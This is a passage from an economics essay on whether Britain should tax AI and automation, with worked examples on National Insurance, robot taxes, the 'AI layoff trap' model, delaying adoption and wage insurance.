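The best-known American estimates come from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo. They put the effective tax rate on labour above 25 percent, and the rate on software and equipment at about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the tax cuts of 2017. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), summarise the paper as arguing that this bias had led to inefficiently high levels of automation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that the best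 mix of taxes on labour and capital would have raised American employment by about 4 percent.

Those rates describe the United States before AI agents, and before Congress made the immediate write-off permanent in 2025. Britain taxes labour at a similar rate, 27 percent for the £35,000 clerk, and full expensing makes the rate on a machine that earns only a normal return close to zero. But Britain has an "atypically low tax burden on ordinary wages" by international standards, according to Neidle (2026) in *Has Britain run out of “other people” to tax?*. Most other rich countries probably favour machines more than Britain does.

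### The legal case

Ryan Abbott and Bret Bogenschneider, both then at the University of Surrey's law school, argued in 2018 that governments had built a system to tax labour rather than capital, and that it stops working once "the labor is capital". A company that automates avoids wage taxes, can deduct the cost of its machines faster than they wear out, and may get exemptions from sales taxes or VAT.

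In their example, a robot costs $50,000 and an employee who produces the same output costs $45,000. Tax benefits that do not apply to people cut the robot's cost to $40,000, so the company automates. In Britain, deductions alone could not make the robot cheaper. With the same prices in pounds and a 25 percent tax rate, the robot would cost £37,500 after tax and the employee £33,750. National Insurance could tip the balance, because employer contributions add £6,000 to a £45,000 salary and bring the employee's pre-tax cost to £51,000, just above the robot's £50,000.

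Abbott and Bogenschneider suggest several remedies, which a government could combine: refusing tax deductions for automated workers, charging an automation tax modelled on unemployment insurance, giving tax breaks for employing people, extending a version of self-employment tax to companies, or raising corporation tax. Only some of these would make the system neutral. If Britain refused the deduction, the company would lose £12,500 of tax relief on a £50,000 robot but keep its relief on wages. The tax system would then favour the employee by more than National Insurance now favours the robot.

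They also estimate the lost revenue at between about $700 billion and $1.5 trillion a year, by applying tax rates of 25 to 55 percent to the $2.7 trillion of American wages that the consultancy McKinsey thought existing technology could eliminate. The calculation assumes that nobody who loses a job ever earns a wage again. Their own history of automation suggests otherwise, since farming's share of American workers fell from 41 percent in 1900 to under 2 percent in 2000 without mass unemployment.

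### Bill Gates and the "unit of labor"

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has made the playing-field argument to a far larger audience. In 2017 he gave the example of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work and pays tax on that income. If a robot takes over the job, he said, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level." Morris (2017), in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*, reports that the robots' owners or makers would pay, and that the money would help retrain workers for jobs in fields such as health and education. Like Radclyffe nine years later, Gates wanted to slow adoption somewhat. He preferred a tax to a ban, which he feared the public might demand if people came to dread automation.

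He returned to the idea in an essay in August 2026 and added AI tokens to the things he would tax. He wrote that employers pay payroll tax when they hire someone but can usually write off a robot straight away, so "the tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines." His point about payroll tax is sound, but the one about write-offs is weaker because employers write off wages too.

Pringle (2026) reports in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* that Gates wants to exempt uses that make medicine and education cheaper from the tax, and thinks a richer society can afford "a little inefficiency" to keep people employed. The second point is a case for abandoning tax neutrality between workers and machines. Companies would sometimes keep a person where a machine would do the job for less, and the justification is that work is good for people.

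Gates told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that he would define a "unit of labor" and charge the same payroll tax on it whether a person or a machine did the work, according to TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026). American employees and employers each pay 7.65 percent of wages, so $50,000 of work would bring in $7,650.

The British government had already responded to a similar suggestion. The MP Neil Duncan-Jordan asked whether companies should pay the equivalent of employer National Insurance for each AI agent that takes over human tasks (Guido Fawkes, *MP suggests tax hike on any business using AI*, 2025). The minister Dan Tomlinson replied that agents have no earnings, so it was "not clear on what basis" the government could impose the charge (HM Treasury, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Gates's unit would provide a basis, but officials counting the units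 would face the same difficulties as in counting human-equivalent hours.

A neutral tax would add the same percentage to the cost of automation as employers already pay on wages. For the two-week data-entry job, employer National Insurance adds about 12 percent to a minimum-wage clerk's pay. The same rate on the automation supplier's £100 bill would be £12, and whichever option was cheaper before tax would still be cheaper afterwards. Gates's version, which charges employer and employee contributions on the clerk's full wage, would come to £152, and Radclyffe's minimum wage to £953. These larger charges would raise more money and slow adoption more, but £12 would be enough to treat the two options equally.

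### The case for leaving inputs untaxed

A 1971 theorem by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees suggests that even the £12 may be a mistake. Under its assumptions, a government that needs revenue should tax what people earn and buy, but not what companies use to produce other things.

Suppose a government wants to raise money from people who eat bread. Taxing ovens would lead bakers to keep their old ones for longer and waste fuel and flour, so the country would have less bread. A tax on bread could raise the same revenue from a larger supply, because bakers would still use the best ovens they could afford. The same reasoning applies to helping the poor, which the government can do through taxes and benefits for households without making production less efficient.

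An AI service is an input, like the oven. The clerk's work is also an input, but the tax on it is a tax on a household's income, and the price of software already includes the same tax on the pay of the people who made it. If a program needed 1,000 hours of British programmers' time and replaced 1,200 hours of equally paid clerks' time, National Insurance would raise both costs by the same proportion and the company's choice would not change. The tax favours software because the price also covers things that are not subject to National Insurance, such as chips, electricity, profit and work done abroad.

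The theorem assumes competitive markets, no untaxed pure profits, no harm to third parties, and a government that can tax each good and each kind of work at its own rate. AI fits these assumptions badly. A few companies supply the leading models and may earn profits well above a normal return. The government also cannot tax a clerk at a lower rate than an engineer on the same pay just because software threatens the clerk's job.

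Economists who drop that last assumption find a case for taxing machines, but usually a limited one. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles concluded in 2022 that a government should tax robots until today's routine workers, who are too old to retrain, have retired. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated that the best tax rate is between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value, which would be at most £3.70 on the £100 job. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites newer work in which taxing AI, rather than capital in general, may become the best policy once office workers are worse off in the labour market than manual workers. None of these results comes close to supporting a charge of nine times the supplier's price.

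A tax on machines could also hurt the workers it is supposed to protect. Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, objected to Gates's first proposal because some robots make workers more valuable, so companies that bought fewer robots might also hire fewer people. A 2021 study by E. Mark Curtis and colleagues supports this. It found that American factories that benefited from faster write-offs for equipment bought more machines and also employed more people. Unlike factory equipment, though, an AI agent that fills in a questionnaire from start to finish may not need an operator.

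### Whether higher labour costs speed up automation

If tax makes companies automate sooner, other increases in the cost of labour should do the same. The best evidence comes from minimum wages, because governments raise them on known dates and by known amounts.

Grace Lordan and David Neumark (2018) studied American minimum wages from 1980 to 2015. They found that a one-dollar rise cut the share of automatable jobs held by low-skilled workers by about 0.4 of a percentage point, with larger effects in manufacturing. Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan (2019) found that after a minimum wage rise, employment fell in low-paid jobs made up of routine mental tasks, compared with other low-paid work, but not in routine manual jobs. Growth in other low-paid work made up for most of the losses.

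A much larger shock in Hungary had a similar result. In the early 2000s, the minimum wage there rose by about 60 percent after inflation. Péter Harasztosi and Attila Lindner (2019) found that companies replaced some labour with equipment, but only about one in ten of the affected workers lost their jobs. Employers passed most of the cost on to customers.

These studies support the claim that higher labour costs encourage automation, particularly of routine office tasks. They also suggest that the effect is modest, even when labour costs rise far more than any British payroll tax has raised them. The technology they cover cost more to install than an AI subscription does now, so companies could be quicker to switch today. But if the software costs a tenth as much as the clerk, adding a few percent to the clerk's wage makes no difference to the decision.

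The rise in employer National Insurance in April 2025 is the nearest British test. Reed (2026), writing for the recruitment firm of the same name, called the £25 billion increase a historic mistake and said clients cancelled hiring plans within a week of the announcement. Recruiters see such decisions early, but they also earn money when companies hire people. The cancelled plans show that employers wanted fewer staff, but not that they bought software instead.

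South Korea has tried the nearest thing to a robot tax. In 2017 it announced a cut of up to two percentage points in a tax deduction worth 3 to 7 percent of companies' spending on automation equipment. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) cites research suggesting that the policy may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. But Korea reduced a subsidy for machines, while Britain's full expensing only gives machines the same tax treatment as wages, so the Korean result is weak evidence about the effects of a new charge on AI.

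### Cutting the tax on jobs instead

The government could narrow the gap without taxing AI by cutting employer National Insurance, which would avoid the need to define a robot or count its hours. Former prime minister Rishi Sunak has urged a rethink of taxes on jobs, according to City AM's *Sunak urges rethink on taxing jobs as AI begins to reshape hiring*.

The obstacle to cutting employer National Insurance is the lost revenue. *AI and NICs* (2026), by the employment law firm Lewis Silkin, puts that revenue at about £108 billion a year, or 9 percent of tax receipts, and forecasts that it will rise. The accountancy publication AB magazine gives a later figure of £148 billion in 2025/26, including the Apprenticeship Levy. On that basis, each percentage point of the 15 percent rate raises a little under £10 billion, though the government pays part of this as an employer.

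Actuarial Post's *Changing a big hitting tax may raise billions but at a cost* reports an HM Revenue and Customs estimate that adding one percentage point to VAT would raise £8.8 billion in 2026/27. Replacing all the revenue from employer National Insurance would therefore mean raising VAT by about 16 points, to roughly 36 percent, and by more if people responded by spending less.

Reversing the April 2025 rise would be more realistic and would cost about £25 billion. It would cut the annual cost of employing the £35,000 clerk by £926, or 2.3 percent. For the two-week data-entry job, the employer would save £36 on a worker who costs £1,519, while the software would still cost £100. Abolishing the tax would save £173. A cut could protect jobs where people and software cost nearly the same, but it wouldn't protect the jobs that Radclyffe's company automates.

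If employer contributions were cut, some of the money would go into pay instead of hiring. The law firm Lewis Silkin describes a 2021 study of Hungary, published by the Institute for Fiscal Studies, that examined such a cut. It found that highly productive companies mostly raised wages, while less productive ones hired more unemployed people. The firm also cites modelling for Austria, in which a cut for the lowest-paid fifth of workers raised total employment by 0.4 percent. Lewis Silkin suggests a lower rate for young workers, perhaps those under 24, which would extend the existing relief to the age group with the weakest hiring. For a 22-year-old on £26,000, a full exemption would save the employer £3,150 a year.

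Looking only at the employer's share of tax can understate how much tax adds to the cost of a worker. Denmark has almost no general payroll tax on employers, but it raises 57 percent of its revenue from taxes on personal income and gains, compared with 40 percent in Britain. If Danish workers bargain over take-home pay, employers still pay for those taxes through higher salaries. If a British government cut employer National Insurance and raised income tax to pay for it, the gap between worker and machine might have hardly narrowed after a few years.

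### The shrinking tax base

If software replaces the clerk on £35,000 and the clerk never works again, the state loses £10,780 a year. If the clerk finds a job that pays 25 percent less, as the long-serving workers in Pennsylvania did, the state loses £3,763 a year, about a third as much.

In AB magazine's worst case for the whole country, AI puts half of all British workers out of a job and the state loses about half of the £528 billion it collects in employment taxes, a shortfall of roughly £266 billion. This calculation holds if none of those people works again and the companies that replaced them pay no more tax on their profits. Neither is likely, but the figure shows how heavily the Treasury depends on wages.

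Bastani and colleagues allow for the extra profits. In their model of the European Union, the effect of automation on tax revenue depends on two things, how much income moves from workers to owners and how much more heavily the government taxes workers:

lost revenue = (tax rate on labour − tax rate on capital) × fall in labour's share of income

If a country taxes labour at 35 percent and capital at 20 percent, and five percent of national income moves from workers to owners, revenue falls by 0.75 percent of national income. Total revenue can still rise if the economy grows. In the model's main scenario, output grows by 12 percent and tax receipts grow by less.

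How this affects the budget depends on what people expect from the state. The annual deficit rises by nearly 1 percent of the economy's output if public services grow in line with demand, and falls by 1.5 percent if the government holds them at their current level. In the main scenario, services could grow by 7.3 percent without worsening the public finances, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 percent. The economists leave out unemployment, which would worsen the result, and assume for their main results that the country's residents own the capital. Wossnig argues that the ownership assumption is wrong for Britain because the owners of the leading AI models are mostly abroad.

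The model does not cover Britain. Its results are worst where governments tax labour much more than capital, and the deficit rises over three times as much in Slovakia and Greece as in the Netherlands. Britain taxes ordinary wages lightly, so it should be among the less affected countries. Even so, a rise in the British deficit of 1 percent of output would be about £30 billion, twice the £15 billion margin forecast at the October Budget for meeting the government's main borrowing rule in 2029–30.

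Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2025), two economists at the University of Virginia, consider what would happen if AI went much further. Irwin and colleagues reproduce their formula for the most that a government could ever collect from labour:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how far taxable pay shrinks when tax rates rise. If ε is 0.5 and capital takes 40 percent of income, roughly as in Britain today, the ceiling is 46 percent of GDP. If capital takes 80 percent, the ceiling falls to 18 percent, about what Britain's employment taxes raise now. The state could therefore keep collecting the same share of GDP from work until capital's share had doubled, but only by raising tax rates on the remaining workers to the point where further increases would stop raising revenue. Long before then, the rising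 rates would give companies a much stronger reason to automate.

Korinek and Lockwood propose a different response for each of two stages. While people still do much of the work, governments should rely more on taxing consumption. People who live on profits pay tax on their spending just as wage earners do, so revenue holds up when income shifts from wages to profits. If AI eventually does nearly everything, little is left to tax except AI capital, and governments must decide how much of it to take. Irwin and colleagues confine their token tax to the first stage, because only the most extreme forecasts include the second.

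Ben Ansell, an Oxford political economist, applies similar thinking to Britain in *Taxing times*, a paper for the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR). He suggests a progressive consumption tax, with a tax-free allowance or a basic income to protect people who spend little. He would add an AI token tax, probably agreed with other countries, and in the extreme case a tax on unearned AI profits. The National's *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (2026) describes IPPR as close to Prime Minister Andy Burnham's leadership team, but the October Budget adopted none of these taxes.

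Ansell's paper also suggests that ageing could strain the public finances far more than AI. IPPR's *Nearly four-fifths of Britain’s rising fiscal costs will come from ageing* (2026) reports that an older population could add almost 10 percent of GDP to the pressure on the public finances by 2075, about ten times the effect of automation in the European model. It also shows that the tax system treats workers worse than both machines and other people. On an income of £45,000, a retired person pays 20p in tax on the next pound, while a young graduate with a student loan loses 37p. This is consistent with Neidle's finding that British wages are lightly taxed compared with wages in other countries.

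Ansell (2026) recalled in *Who pays tax after the AI revolution?*, published in November, that newspapers had attacked a minor proposal to charge working pensioners a little more and ignored his plans for a tax base eroded by AI, which he thinks will matter far more. PQ magazine's *Time to modernise the tax base* reports that OpenAI itself has suggested taxes on automated labour, because it expects payroll taxes to shrink as profits grow.

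Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to share out costs and gains, and to pay for regulators. They argue that a government should choose a tax that suits its reason. A broad tax on spending suits the revenue problem better than a charge on human-equivalent hours, because it raises money whether a person or a program did the work. It leaves companies as free to automate as before. People who have lost their jobs also pay it every time they shop, so Ansell would pair it with an allowance.

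## Whether slowing the adoption of AI would do more good than harm

A broad tax on spending could replace the revenue the state loses to automation, but it would not give office workers more time to find other jobs, and time was what Radclyffe wanted in May. His case for slowing adoption rests on four premises, though he did not set them out himself:

1. AI can eliminate jobs faster than people find new ones.
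2. The companies that adopt AI do not bear the full cost of this.
3. A charge would make companies adopt AI more slowly.
4. The delay is worth more than the output the country gives up in the meantime.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, thinks predictions of mass job losses rest on the "lump-of-labor fallacy", according to Fortune (2026). This is the belief that an economy has only a fixed amount of work to do. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks work will run out, but Radclyffe's argument depends only on people taking time to find new jobs after AI replaces them. If software takes over a job in a month and the worker needs two years to find another, they lose two years' pay however much work there is in the long run. The Carnegie Endowment lists both the speed and the strength of job creation among the points that divide people excited about AI from those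 alarmed by it.

### When a lost job is an externality

An externality is a harm that a decision does to people who had no part in it. Suppose a factory saves £30 by tipping a tonne of waste into a river, and a fishery downstream loses £50 worth of fish. Together, the two businesses are £20 worse off. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges the factory for the harm. At £50 a tonne, the factory stops tipping. If the cheapest other way to get rid of the waste cost £80, the factory would pay the tax and keep tipping. This would be the right result, because the lost fish are worth only £50.

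Economists would not automatically call a lost job an externality. When an insurer switches to a cheaper stationer, the old stationer loses sales, but the insurer and the new stationer gain. In the same way, the salary a clerk loses is money the insurer saves. A Pigouvian tax is justified only if the job loss also imposes a further cost that the insurer ignores.

One such cost falls on the state. While the £35,000 clerk is out of work, the state loses £10,780 a year in tax and may also pay benefits. If the clerk finds a similar job after six months, the lost tax is £5,390, which a single charge of that amount would recover from the insurer. A charge at the minimum wage would cost the insurer £24,785 every year, even after the clerk had gone back to work.

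In *Taxing robots?*, the Yale economist Shiller (2017) was more concerned with harm to communities. He cited Edmund Phelps, who wrote that people need a "place in society – a calling" and that a whole community can suffer when many of its members cannot support a family by working. Shiller compared a robot tax to the alcohol tax that accompanied the end of Prohibition in the United States, a milder way to discourage drinking than the failed ban. He wanted a moderate, perhaps temporary, tax on robots, with the money going to people who had to change careers.

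Shiller also answered economists who want to leave machines untaxed. He argued that every practical tax discourages something, and cited a 1927 paper by Frank Ramsey that recommended spreading taxes over all activities at different rates. He thought a robot tax would last longer than higher taxes on the rich, which governments usually impose in wartime and then reverse. But he did not suggest a rate, and it is hard to base an hourly rate on the value of a community's sense of purpose.

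### An automation arms race

Lost sales are an easier cost to calculate. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University describe how a company that replaces its staff reduces the sales of every other company, because workers are also customers.

In a hypothetical industry of seven identical companies, a task costs £100 if a person does it and £30 if AI does it, so a company saves £70 by automating it. The worker recovers £30 of the lost wage, from another job or from benefits, and is £70 worse off. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry's sales fall by £35.

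The seven companies share the lost sales equally, so the company that automated the task loses £5 and its six rivals lose £30 between them. Because automating saves the company £70 and loses it only £5, it goes ahead, and so does each of its rivals. A company that holds back still loses sales whenever another one automates, but has no savings to make up for them. Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that companies will keep automating even if they all know they are shrinking their own market.

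In the formulas below, w is the wage for a task and c is the cost of having AI do it. λ is the share of income that workers spend in the industry, η is the share of lost income they get back, and N is the number of companies.

saving: s = w − c

lost sales: ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

correcting tax = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

The tax charges each company for the sales its rivals lose. On a £100 task, the lost sales total £35 across all companies. With seven companies, each bears £5 of that loss itself, so the tax is £30. With hundreds of companies, each bears almost none of it, and the tax approaches £35. A company with no rivals would need no tax, because it would bear the whole loss.

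#### How much companies would automate

Some tasks are harder to automate than others. Falk and Tsoukalas assume that the cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily, at a rate they call k. If k equals the wage, the next £100 task costs £10 to convert when a company has automated a tenth of its work and £70 when it has automated seven tenths. A company stops when this cost uses up its saving:

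share automated = (s − tax − ℓ/N) ÷ k

The table uses the same numbers as above, with k equal to the wage and so many companies that ℓ/N is close to zero. Falk and Tsoukalas chose most of these values to draw a graph, so the results are an illustration, not a forecast. The last column assumes the government returns the tax revenue to the companies.

| Tax on each automated task | Tasks automated | Fall in workers' income | Companies' gain per £100 of original wages |
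|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 49% | £0 |
| 26% of the wage | 44% | 31% | £5.72 |
| 35% of the wage (correcting tax) | 35% | 25% | £6.13 |
| 100% of the wage | 0% | 0% | £0 |

Without a tax, the companies save £49 on every £100 of wages, but they spend £24.50 of it on fitting AI into the business and lose the other £24.50 in sales, so they make no more profit than if they had automated nothing. With the correcting tax, they automate half as much and are £6.13 better off.

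The 26 percent tax would replace the income tax and National Insurance on a minimum-wage worker's pay. In this example it achieves 93 percent of the companies' possible gain, even though nobody designed it to do so. A charge equal to the full minimum wage is larger than the £70 saving, so it stops all automation of minimum-wage work. It would also be just enough to stop automation of the £35,000 clerk's work. On these numbers, £12.71 an hour is the correcting tax only for jobs that pay about £36 an hour, or £71,000 a year.

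Falk and Tsoukalas also explain why other policies would not stop the arms race. A 25 percent tax on profits takes a quarter of what a company gains by automating and a quarter of what it loses, so the company makes the same choice as before. Companies could agree to hold back, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and could not easily check whether the others were keeping it. Better AI makes the problem worse because each company tries to take customers by producing more than its rivals, and when they all do this, the gains cancel out.

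### What the result depends on

In the basic version of the model, companies produce just as much after they automate. Their revenue falls because customers have less to spend and prices drop, so anyone who still has a job gets the same goods for less money. Much of the £35 that companies lose is therefore a gain for their customers, like the insurer's gain from a cheaper stationer. Falk and Tsoukalas add up profits and wages in money. When discussing more productive AI, they acknowledge that this understates what people gain from lower prices.

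Leaving out these gains makes a big difference if the government cares about workers. The 35 percent tax in the example is the rate that maximises profits, with no weight given to workers' income. If a pound of workers' income counts for even half as much as a pound of profit, the best amount of automation is none. This seems to support Radclyffe's largest charge. But the same arithmetic also leads to a conclusion that few people would accept about a combine harvester. If wages and profits count equally, it would reject a machine that did the work for free, since workers would lose £70 and companies £35 to save £100.

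#### Whether spending would really fall

Lost sales hurt the whole country if prices do not fall quickly enough. Companies then sell less and lay off more people, which reduces spending again. The Jackpot's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* calls this a "paradox of productivity", in which each company automates to raise its profits and all of them end up with lower sales.

A central bank can usually respond to weak demand by cutting interest rates, which encourages people to borrow and spend. The Bank of England's rate is 4 percent, so it has room to cut before reaching zero. At present, AI may be raising demand instead. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026), in *Monetary Policy During Technological Transformation*, argue that companies spend heavily to adopt a new technology before it makes them more productive, which raises demand and inflation at first. The demand externality would matter most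 later, if incomes fell after the investment boom ended.

Owners also spend money. In a version of the model without conversion costs, sales would not fall if owners bought the industry's products with half of what they saved by automating, the same share as the workers in the example. With the conversion costs in the table, owners' spending matters much less. If there are seven companies, it lowers the share of tasks they automate only from 65 percent to 61 percent. Owners who live abroad would add less to British sales.

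#### Cheap software and quick re-employment

For office work, the weakest part of the example may be its costs of fitting AI into a business. If k is no more than 35 percent of the wage, companies automate everything, which also maximises their combined profits. A tax would then have nothing to correct. The 26 percent tax would not slow adoption either, because companies would still save money on every task. EA Global AI's software works inside Word and Excel, so its clients' costs may be closer to those in this case than to those in the table.

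How much income workers recover matters just as much. The correcting tax is 35 percent of the wage if displaced clerks get back 30 percent of their income. It falls to 12.5 percent, or £1.59 an hour for minimum-wage work, if they get back 75 percent, like the long-serving workers in Pennsylvania. If their new jobs pay just as well, the tax falls to zero. If the new jobs pay better, companies automate too little and the government should subsidise automation.

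Falk and Tsoukalas think re-employment at lower pay is the more likely outcome, given what happened after past layoffs. They accept that displacement has not yet been fast or large enough to produce the trap's effects, which would be falling profits alongside mass layoffs.

The newsletter Unpopular Front criticized the tax from a socialist position, calling it "kind of milquetoast" for such a deep problem. Its author argued that if competition forces companies to do something that harms them all, society should have a say in how much they invest and how fast they automate. But in the model, a tax at the right rate fixes the problem completely, so the case for public control of investment has to rest on other grounds, such as who should own AI. Public planners would also need to know which tasks to automate, whereas a tax leaves that decision to companies, which know their own costs.

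### Other reasons to slow automation

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi note in *Inefficient Automation* (2025) that many people cannot borrow when they lose their jobs. Suppose automation costs a group of clerks £100 this year, while they look for work, and raises incomes by £115 next year. An investor who can borrow at 5 percent would call this a good deal. A clerk who cannot pay the rent might not give up £100 now even for £130 next year. Companies decide as the investor would, so they automate too fast. Beraja and Zorzi conclude that the government should slow automation even if it does not want to redistribute income.

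This argument fits Radclyffe's aim of buying time better than the lost-sales argument does, because the harm comes from the speed of the change. The government could also reduce that harm by giving displaced workers enough benefits or loans to live on while they look for new jobs, and there would then be less reason to hold companies back.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles give a different reason for a robot tax, which they would end when today's routine workers retire. The government would like to help people whose work robots can do, but it cannot single them out through income tax, which depends on earnings rather than type of work. A robot tax helps them by raising their pay relative to everyone else's. The tax falls to zero over time because new workers can see what robots do and choose other careers.

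A clerk who is 55 now will reach the state pension age of 67 in 2038, so a tax to protect that generation might last about twelve years. But in the American payroll data, experienced workers have kept their jobs and people aged 22 to 25 have fared worst. Young people can still choose another career, so this theory gives little reason to protect jobs they have not yet started.

Costinot and Werning argue that a robot tax is worth having if the benefit of narrowing the gap between high and low pay outweighs the lost efficiency. They put the best tax at between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value, and found that it may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises. A minister with a reserve power, however, would be inclined to raise the charge as more jobs disappeared.

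A government concerned about inequality might even want to subsidise AI. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, divide workers into mental and manual workers. AI lowers the pay of mental workers relative to manual workers. While mental workers still earn more, this narrows the pay gap, and the best policy is to subsidise AI and tax ordinary machinery. Once AI has lowered mental workers' pay so much that they start to consider manual jobs, the best policy is instead to tax AI and subsidise machinery.

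Growiec and colleagues think this point could arrive soon, but they do not estimate a date or a tax rate. British evidence suggests it has not arrived. Klein Teeselink found that employment fell most at high-paying companies, where a subsidy would still be justified under this theory. The model also leaves out unemployment and assumes that people cannot change which kind of work they are good at, so it cannot show whether a sudden wave of job losses would justify a temporary charge.

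### The output a delay would cost

Lawrence Summers, who called the robot tax protectionism against progress, asked why anyone would single out robots when airport check-in kiosks and word processors also save labour. According to Mitha, Summers wanted the government to let the economy produce more and then share the extra output through taxes and benefits. He also favoured retraining, wage subsidies and public jobs for people who needed them.

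Seamans argues similarly in an article for Brookings that a robot tax would slow adoption, especially in manufacturing, where robots are easier to define, and that slower adoption would probably mean less growth. He would rather narrow the gap between taxes on workers and taxes on capital, and remove obstacles to changing jobs. Progress warns that a direct tax on AI could also discourage tools that make workers more productive or their work more satisfying.

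In 2017, the columnist Noah Smith had the opposite worry from Radclyffe. According to Naked Capitalism's *Taxing Robots?* (2017), he thought weak productivity and falling business investment showed that rich countries were adopting technology too slowly, and that a tax could slow adoption further. Companies adopt AI much faster than they adopted most earlier technology, so his evidence is out of date. His point about productivity still matters in Britain, where productivity has grown slowly since the 2008 financial crisis.

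Conger, whose factory is near Port Talbot, told Thomas that governments should encourage the use of AI because it could "absolutely transform Welsh manufacturing" within two or three years. If a company has 100 workers who each produce £60,000 worth of goods a year, a 20 percent rise in productivity is worth £1.2 million a year. Conger did not say how much of his company's gain came from AI rather than other automation, or how much productivity would have risen anyway. But his staff work alongside the machines, so a charge on human-equivalent hours could make the company less productive without saving any jobs.

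#### How much a delay would have to achieve

A one-year delay might help the £35,000 clerk find another job faster, because fewer clerks would be looking at the same time. It would also cost the insurer £36,900, because the clerk costs £39,500 a year to employ and software could do the work for £2,600. If the clerk's work is worth £39,500 a year, a rough estimate is that the delay would have to shorten the clerk's time out of work by about 11 months to make up for the insurer's loss.

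Few delays would achieve this, but the clerk probably needs the money more than the insurer's shareholders do. If a pound lost by the clerk counts three times as much as a pound lost by the insurer, the delay only has to spare the clerk just under four months of unemployment to do more good than harm.

The price of the software matters more than this weighting. If the AI service costs £37,000, a year's delay costs the insurer only £2,500, and the country gains overall if the delay shortens the clerk's unemployment by about three and a half weeks. The case for slowing adoption is therefore strongest when AI is only slightly cheaper than a person. A small charge would be enough to delay such automation. A charge at the minimum wage would also delay automation that saves up to £24,785 a year, where a year's delay could cost almost ten times the £2,500. Even with that charge, the insurer would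 still buy the £2,600 software.

These calculations consider a single clerk, but the chance of finding another job depends on how many people lose theirs at once. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes three possible paths for the American economy up to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. A charge on AI would then reduce growth somewhat while preventing very little unemployment.

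In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's mental work by 2030 and nearly one in five mental workers is unemployed. Radclyffe's fears would have come true, but the economy would be growing by 15 percent a year, so each year of delay would be very expensive. Workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent, but their total pay would still be higher than before once the economy had grown by a third, which takes a little over two years at that rate. The country could easily afford to support the unemployed, but the government would have to tax some of the gains to do it.

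#### Waiting for better information

Radclyffe's case for slowing adoption is stronger when it rests on uncertainty about AI's effects than on any single forecast. An insurer that waits a year can still automate its claims department, but it cannot easily rebuild the department after closing it. If the government expects to learn much more about AI and jobs over that year, it may be worth giving up some output to delay the decision.

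The argument for slowing adoption depends on what the government does with the extra time. Slower adoption would also mean learning about AI's effects more slowly, because researchers can study them only where companies use AI. If ministers spent the year setting up support for displaced workers, the delay could be worthwhile even if they learned nothing. If they did nothing, the delay would only postpone the same job losses.

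A charge might also fail to slow adoption much. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan found in their model that higher interest rates hardly affect how fast companies adopt a new technology. Since early 2023, loan rates at large American banks have risen 0.4 of a percentage point more for companies in industries that supply the AI build-out than for other borrowers at the same bank. Even so, lending commitments for investment grew about 6 percent more for those companies. They build AI infrastructure and do not represent ordinary offices, but the finding suggests that a small rise in costs does not deter companies that expect large gains.

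### South Korea's smaller tax break

Faivre and Cen cite research on South Korea's 2017 cut in tax relief, which may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. This research gives some support to the idea that companies hire more people when machines cost more. But the cut made a £100,000 machine at most £2,000 more expensive after tax, so it provides little evidence of what a charge as large as Radclyffe's would do. In the Falk and Tsoukalas example, a 2 percent rise in the cost of AI would reduce the share of tasks that companies automate from 70 percent to 69.4 percent, whereas a charge at the minimum wage would raise the client's bill for the two-week data-entry job more than tenfold, from £100 to £1,053.

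Cutting a tax break can look cost-effective even if it adds only a few jobs, because it also saves the government money. A new charge on AI would raise money too, but the government would have to define what to tax and hire inspectors to enforce it. Korean officials only had to change the rate of an existing tax relief for industrial equipment.

### Paying people instead of slowing machines

*Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, sorts policies for workers into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Radclyffe's charge would be a brake. The main alternative is to let automation go ahead and give money to the people who lose out.

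Marginal Revolution (2017), an economics blog, asked why a government that wanted to help workers would tax robots when it could subsidise wages. A company that finds robots too expensive might use more natural resources instead of hiring people. A wage subsidy rewards companies only when they employ someone, but the government must pay for it, while a tax on robots raises money.

#### Wage insurance

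When someone loses a job and takes another at lower pay, wage insurance covers part of the difference. If the clerk earning £35,000 moved to a job that paid 25 percent less, they would lose £8,750 a year, and a scheme that covered half of that would pay £4,375. If the employer still chose to automate, the smaller tax on AI, at £3.28 per human-equivalent hour, would raise about £6,400 a year from the software that replaced the clerk, enough to cover the payment.

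The United States has tried wage insurance for workers over 50 who lost jobs to foreign competition. Those who took lower-paid jobs could receive half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the long run, and that the scheme paid for itself. It helped because workers received the money only once they took a job. It would do less for clerks if AI had cut office jobs everywhere and they could not find even lower-paid work.

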